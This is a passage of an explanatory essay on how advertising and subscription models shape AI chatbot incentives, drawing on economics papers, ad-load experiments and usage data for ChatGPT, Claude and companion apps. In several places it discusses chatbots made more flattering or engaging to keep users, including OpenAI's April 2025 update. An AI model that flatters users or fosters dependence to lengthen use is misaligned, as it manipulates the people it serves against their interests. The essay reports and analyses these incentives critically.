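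*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) studies competition between social media platforms when some users ignore the harm to themselves. If most users ignore it, the dominant platform earns most by showing as much harmful content as it can. If enough users take the harm into account, the platform cuts back to keep them. People who move to a smaller competitor can therefore leave those who stay worse off, because the dominant platform no longer has to please the careful users. Similarly, if the people most worried about engagement leave ChatGPT for Claude, OpenAI could have less reason to restrain itself with its remaining users. The result applies less well to a chatbot that earns nothing from extra hours of use.

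Economists also disagree about what ads do to people's spending. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, assume that some people think ads are more informative than they are. Those people buy too much, which raises prices for everyone else, so users do worse under ads than under subscriptions. Acemoglu and colleagues find the loss is larger when a platform offers both kinds of plan, as OpenAI does.

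Ji and colleagues find instead that a moderate limit on ads can be better for consumers than a complete ban, because some ad revenue pays for better answers. But even in their model, people on ad-free plans can lose, because the company makes its middle plans worse. This leaves ad-free subscribers with a poorer alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same service. The two papers differ partly because Ji and colleagues assume that people know what a good answer is worth to them. Their model therefore leaves out overuse, and its case for a moderate limit is stronger for homework help than for companionship.

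### Experiments that changed the number of ads

Pandora, a music-streaming service, gave almost 35 million listeners different numbers of audio ads for 21 months from June 2014. Each extra ad an hour cut listening by about 2.1%, according to *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Most of the fall came from people listening on fewer days or leaving altogether, and about a fifth came from people listening less on the days they used Pandora. More ads also led more people to buy an ad-free subscription.

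At the earlier estimate of four ads an hour, people would use ChatGPT about 8% less if they reacted as Pandora's listeners did. They would probably react less strongly, because an ad in a box below an answer is easier to ignore than one that interrupts music.

People spend only slightly more time on Facebook when most of its ads are hidden. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 Americans install a browser extension. For one group, it hid most of the ads, cutting the number they saw by 82%, and their time on Facebook rose by 6% over six weeks. For another group, it replaced their ads with ones Facebook had chosen for other people, and they spent 13% less time there in the long run. Better-targeted ads may therefore help keep people on a platform.

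Facebook has also kept ads out of the newsfeeds of 0.5% of its users since 2013. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025), researchers offered 53,083 people, some with ads and some without, various sums to give up Facebook for a month. The median user with ads would have accepted $31.04 and the median user without them $31.95, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five of the seven researchers worked for Meta at the time.

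All three experiments measured how much ads annoy people, but they couldn't measure how ads change the product, because the people who saw fewer ads were still using a service designed for everyone else. Similarly, someone who skips television commercials still watches programmes that the network chose in order to sell commercials. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used their results to simulate a Facebook funded by subscriptions, and found that users were better off with ads. But the simulation held the quality of posts constant, and critics expect ads to damage that quality.

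In another experiment, described in *Toxic content and user engagement on social media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues), researchers hid toxic posts from people on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The participants, who numbered 742 according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads. A platform that removed such posts would therefore lose ad revenue, at least in the short run. This gives platforms an incentive to keep toxic posts, but the experiment doesn't show that any platform promotes them on purpose.

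Ads are therefore unlikely to protect people much by annoying them. Even if ads cut use of ChatGPT by 8%, OpenAI could offset the drop by making the chatbot engaging enough to raise use by about 9%.

### ChatGPT's first ten months with ads

No public study seems to compare ChatGPT users who see ads with similar users who don't, or to test whether ChatGPT became more flattering or harder to leave after February 2026. When OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of trust, it gave no figures for session length or retention.

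If anything, people have been spending less time in ChatGPT. Apptopia, a firm that tracks app use, found that time per daily user was roughly steady in the first weeks after the ads began. It then fell 18.3%, from 25.2 minutes a day on 2 March to 20.6 on 11 May, according to Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress*. In August, Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) put daily time at about 22 minutes for Americans.

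Ads are unlikely to explain much of this fall. Only about 17% of daily users were getting ads by May, according to Sensor Tower figures in *ChatGPT's market share slips below 50% for first time*. Even if those users had gone from average use to none, the overall average would have fallen by about 17%, less than the reported 18.3%, assuming both firms were describing the same population.

Time per user had also fallen before there were any ads. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT's mobile app is seeing slowing download growth and daily use* reported in October 2025 that it was down 22.5% in the United States since July, and suggested that one cause might be OpenAI's work to make its models less sycophantic. If so, reducing flattery shortened use more than ads have since, but nobody has tested this.

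These figures are rough. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* put use of the ChatGPT app at 17 minutes a day in November 2025, about a third less than Apptopia's figure for the following March. It is also early to judge, because most of the countries where ChatGPT now shows ads have had them for only a few months. The effect of ads on Pandora listeners took 12 to 15 months to level off, and *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a second Pandora experiment in which it took more than a year.

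Time spent is a poor measure of danger. Claude, which carries no ads, had the highest time per daily user of any major chatbot app in January 2026, at 34.7 minutes (Fortune, 2026). *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) reports that Claude's heaviest users went from 39 minutes a day in June 2025 to 186 in December. Blacker, who works for Apptopia, thinks they were probably using it for work. Many people would have blamed the ads for a similar jump in ChatGPT's figures after February.

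### What each kind of company gains

The table applies the earlier profit formula to four ways of charging for a chatbot.

| Arrangement | From longer use | From return visits | From emotional attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-funded assistant | More ads to sell, which pays only if they earn more than the computing costs | More chances to reach people who are about to buy something | More visits and more personal detail for choosing ads |
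| Subscription assistant | Higher costs, unless longer use leads to renewals or upgrades | Habits that make people renew | Fewer cancellations |
| Subscription companion app | Higher costs, but conversation is what customers pay for, so probably more renewals | Habits that make people renew | The main reason to subscribe and to stay |
| Workplace tool paid per use | Revenue from every request, until the employer questions the bill | More paid work | Very little, since the employer chooses the tool |

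All four companies gain from return visits, so removing ads doesn't remove the incentive to make chatbot use habitual. Frequent users are also more likely to stay. According to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), about 68% of people who used AI apps very often in one month did so again the next month and almost none stopped altogether, while half of light users dropped out each month.

A chatbot company may leave out ads in order to keep its users. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a company for which showing many ads brings in more money at first but later drives away users and subscribers. In the model, the company does better to leave out an ad whenever the likely gain in later visits and subscriptions is worth more than the ad's revenue. Competition strengthens this effect because annoyed users can switch to another chatbot. So a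 company that shows few ads can still want its users to find the product hard to give up.

A company that sells subscriptions to a companion app has the strongest incentive to encourage emotional attachment, even without ads. Its most profitable customer is devoted to the companion but talks little, because each hour of conversation costs the company money. Ads would make those hours profitable too. On Chai, a companion app that shows pop-up ads, people spent an average of 72 minutes a day in September 2024, according to Olson. At the earlier example's rates, that use would come to 36 hours a month, cost $3.60 in computing and bring in $5.40 from ads. A company that runs a companion app with ads therefore has more reason to encourage dependence than it would under any of the four arrangements in the table.

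An ad-funded assistant is harder to judge. It may be safer than a companion chatbot sold by subscription as long as advertisers pay mostly for clicks, because a long conversation about someone's feelings then brings in little revenue.

### How long a no-ads promise can last

Investors will probably press a popular ad-free chatbot to sell ads eventually. Platform Papers' *Advertising is an emergent property* argues that successful platforms tend to adopt ads even after rejecting them. WhatsApp's founders explained in 2012 why they didn't sell ads. Facebook bought the company in 2014, both founders had left by 2018, and ads arrived in the app in 2025. OpenAI changed its mind about ads much faster, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026) links this to internal documents that projected a $14 billion loss. Perplexity dropped its ads, so the pattern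 isn't universal.

For now, keeping its promise not to put ads in Claude costs Anthropic little, because businesses bring in most of its revenue. EMARKETER expects ChatGPT's ad business to earn $3.50 per user in 2026 and $60 in 2030, according to Digiday. If Claude had 100 million users, ads at the 2026 rate would bring in $350 million a year, about 3.5% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At the 2030 rate they would bring in $6 billion a year, which shareholders would find much harder to turn down. The forecast may be far too high, but Anthropic will be more tempted to sell ads if they do well in other chatbots.

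A company could make a promise not to run ads harder to break by writing it into subscribers' contracts, with compensation if ads appear. It could also write the promise into its corporate charter before selling shares to the public. Investors would then know the terms when they bought, and the company could run ads only if shareholders voted to allow them. A law would be more durable and would bind competitors too, so no company would lose money by being the only one without ads. The Youth AI Privacy Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2026, would ban chatbot ads aimed at minors, as Ji and colleagues note.

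A company that made a binding promise not to show ads in the chat could still use conversations to choose ads elsewhere, as Meta does, or keep a flattering model because people return to it. A more useful promise would be not to choose a model because it raises return visits or lengthens conversations, and to let an outside auditor check the test results. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights proposes independent audits of AI advertising and a strict separation between staff who work on ads and staff who work on making models serve users' interests. But the problem with the April 2025 update came from how OpenAI trained and tested the model, so an auditor who saw only the advertising system would have missed it.
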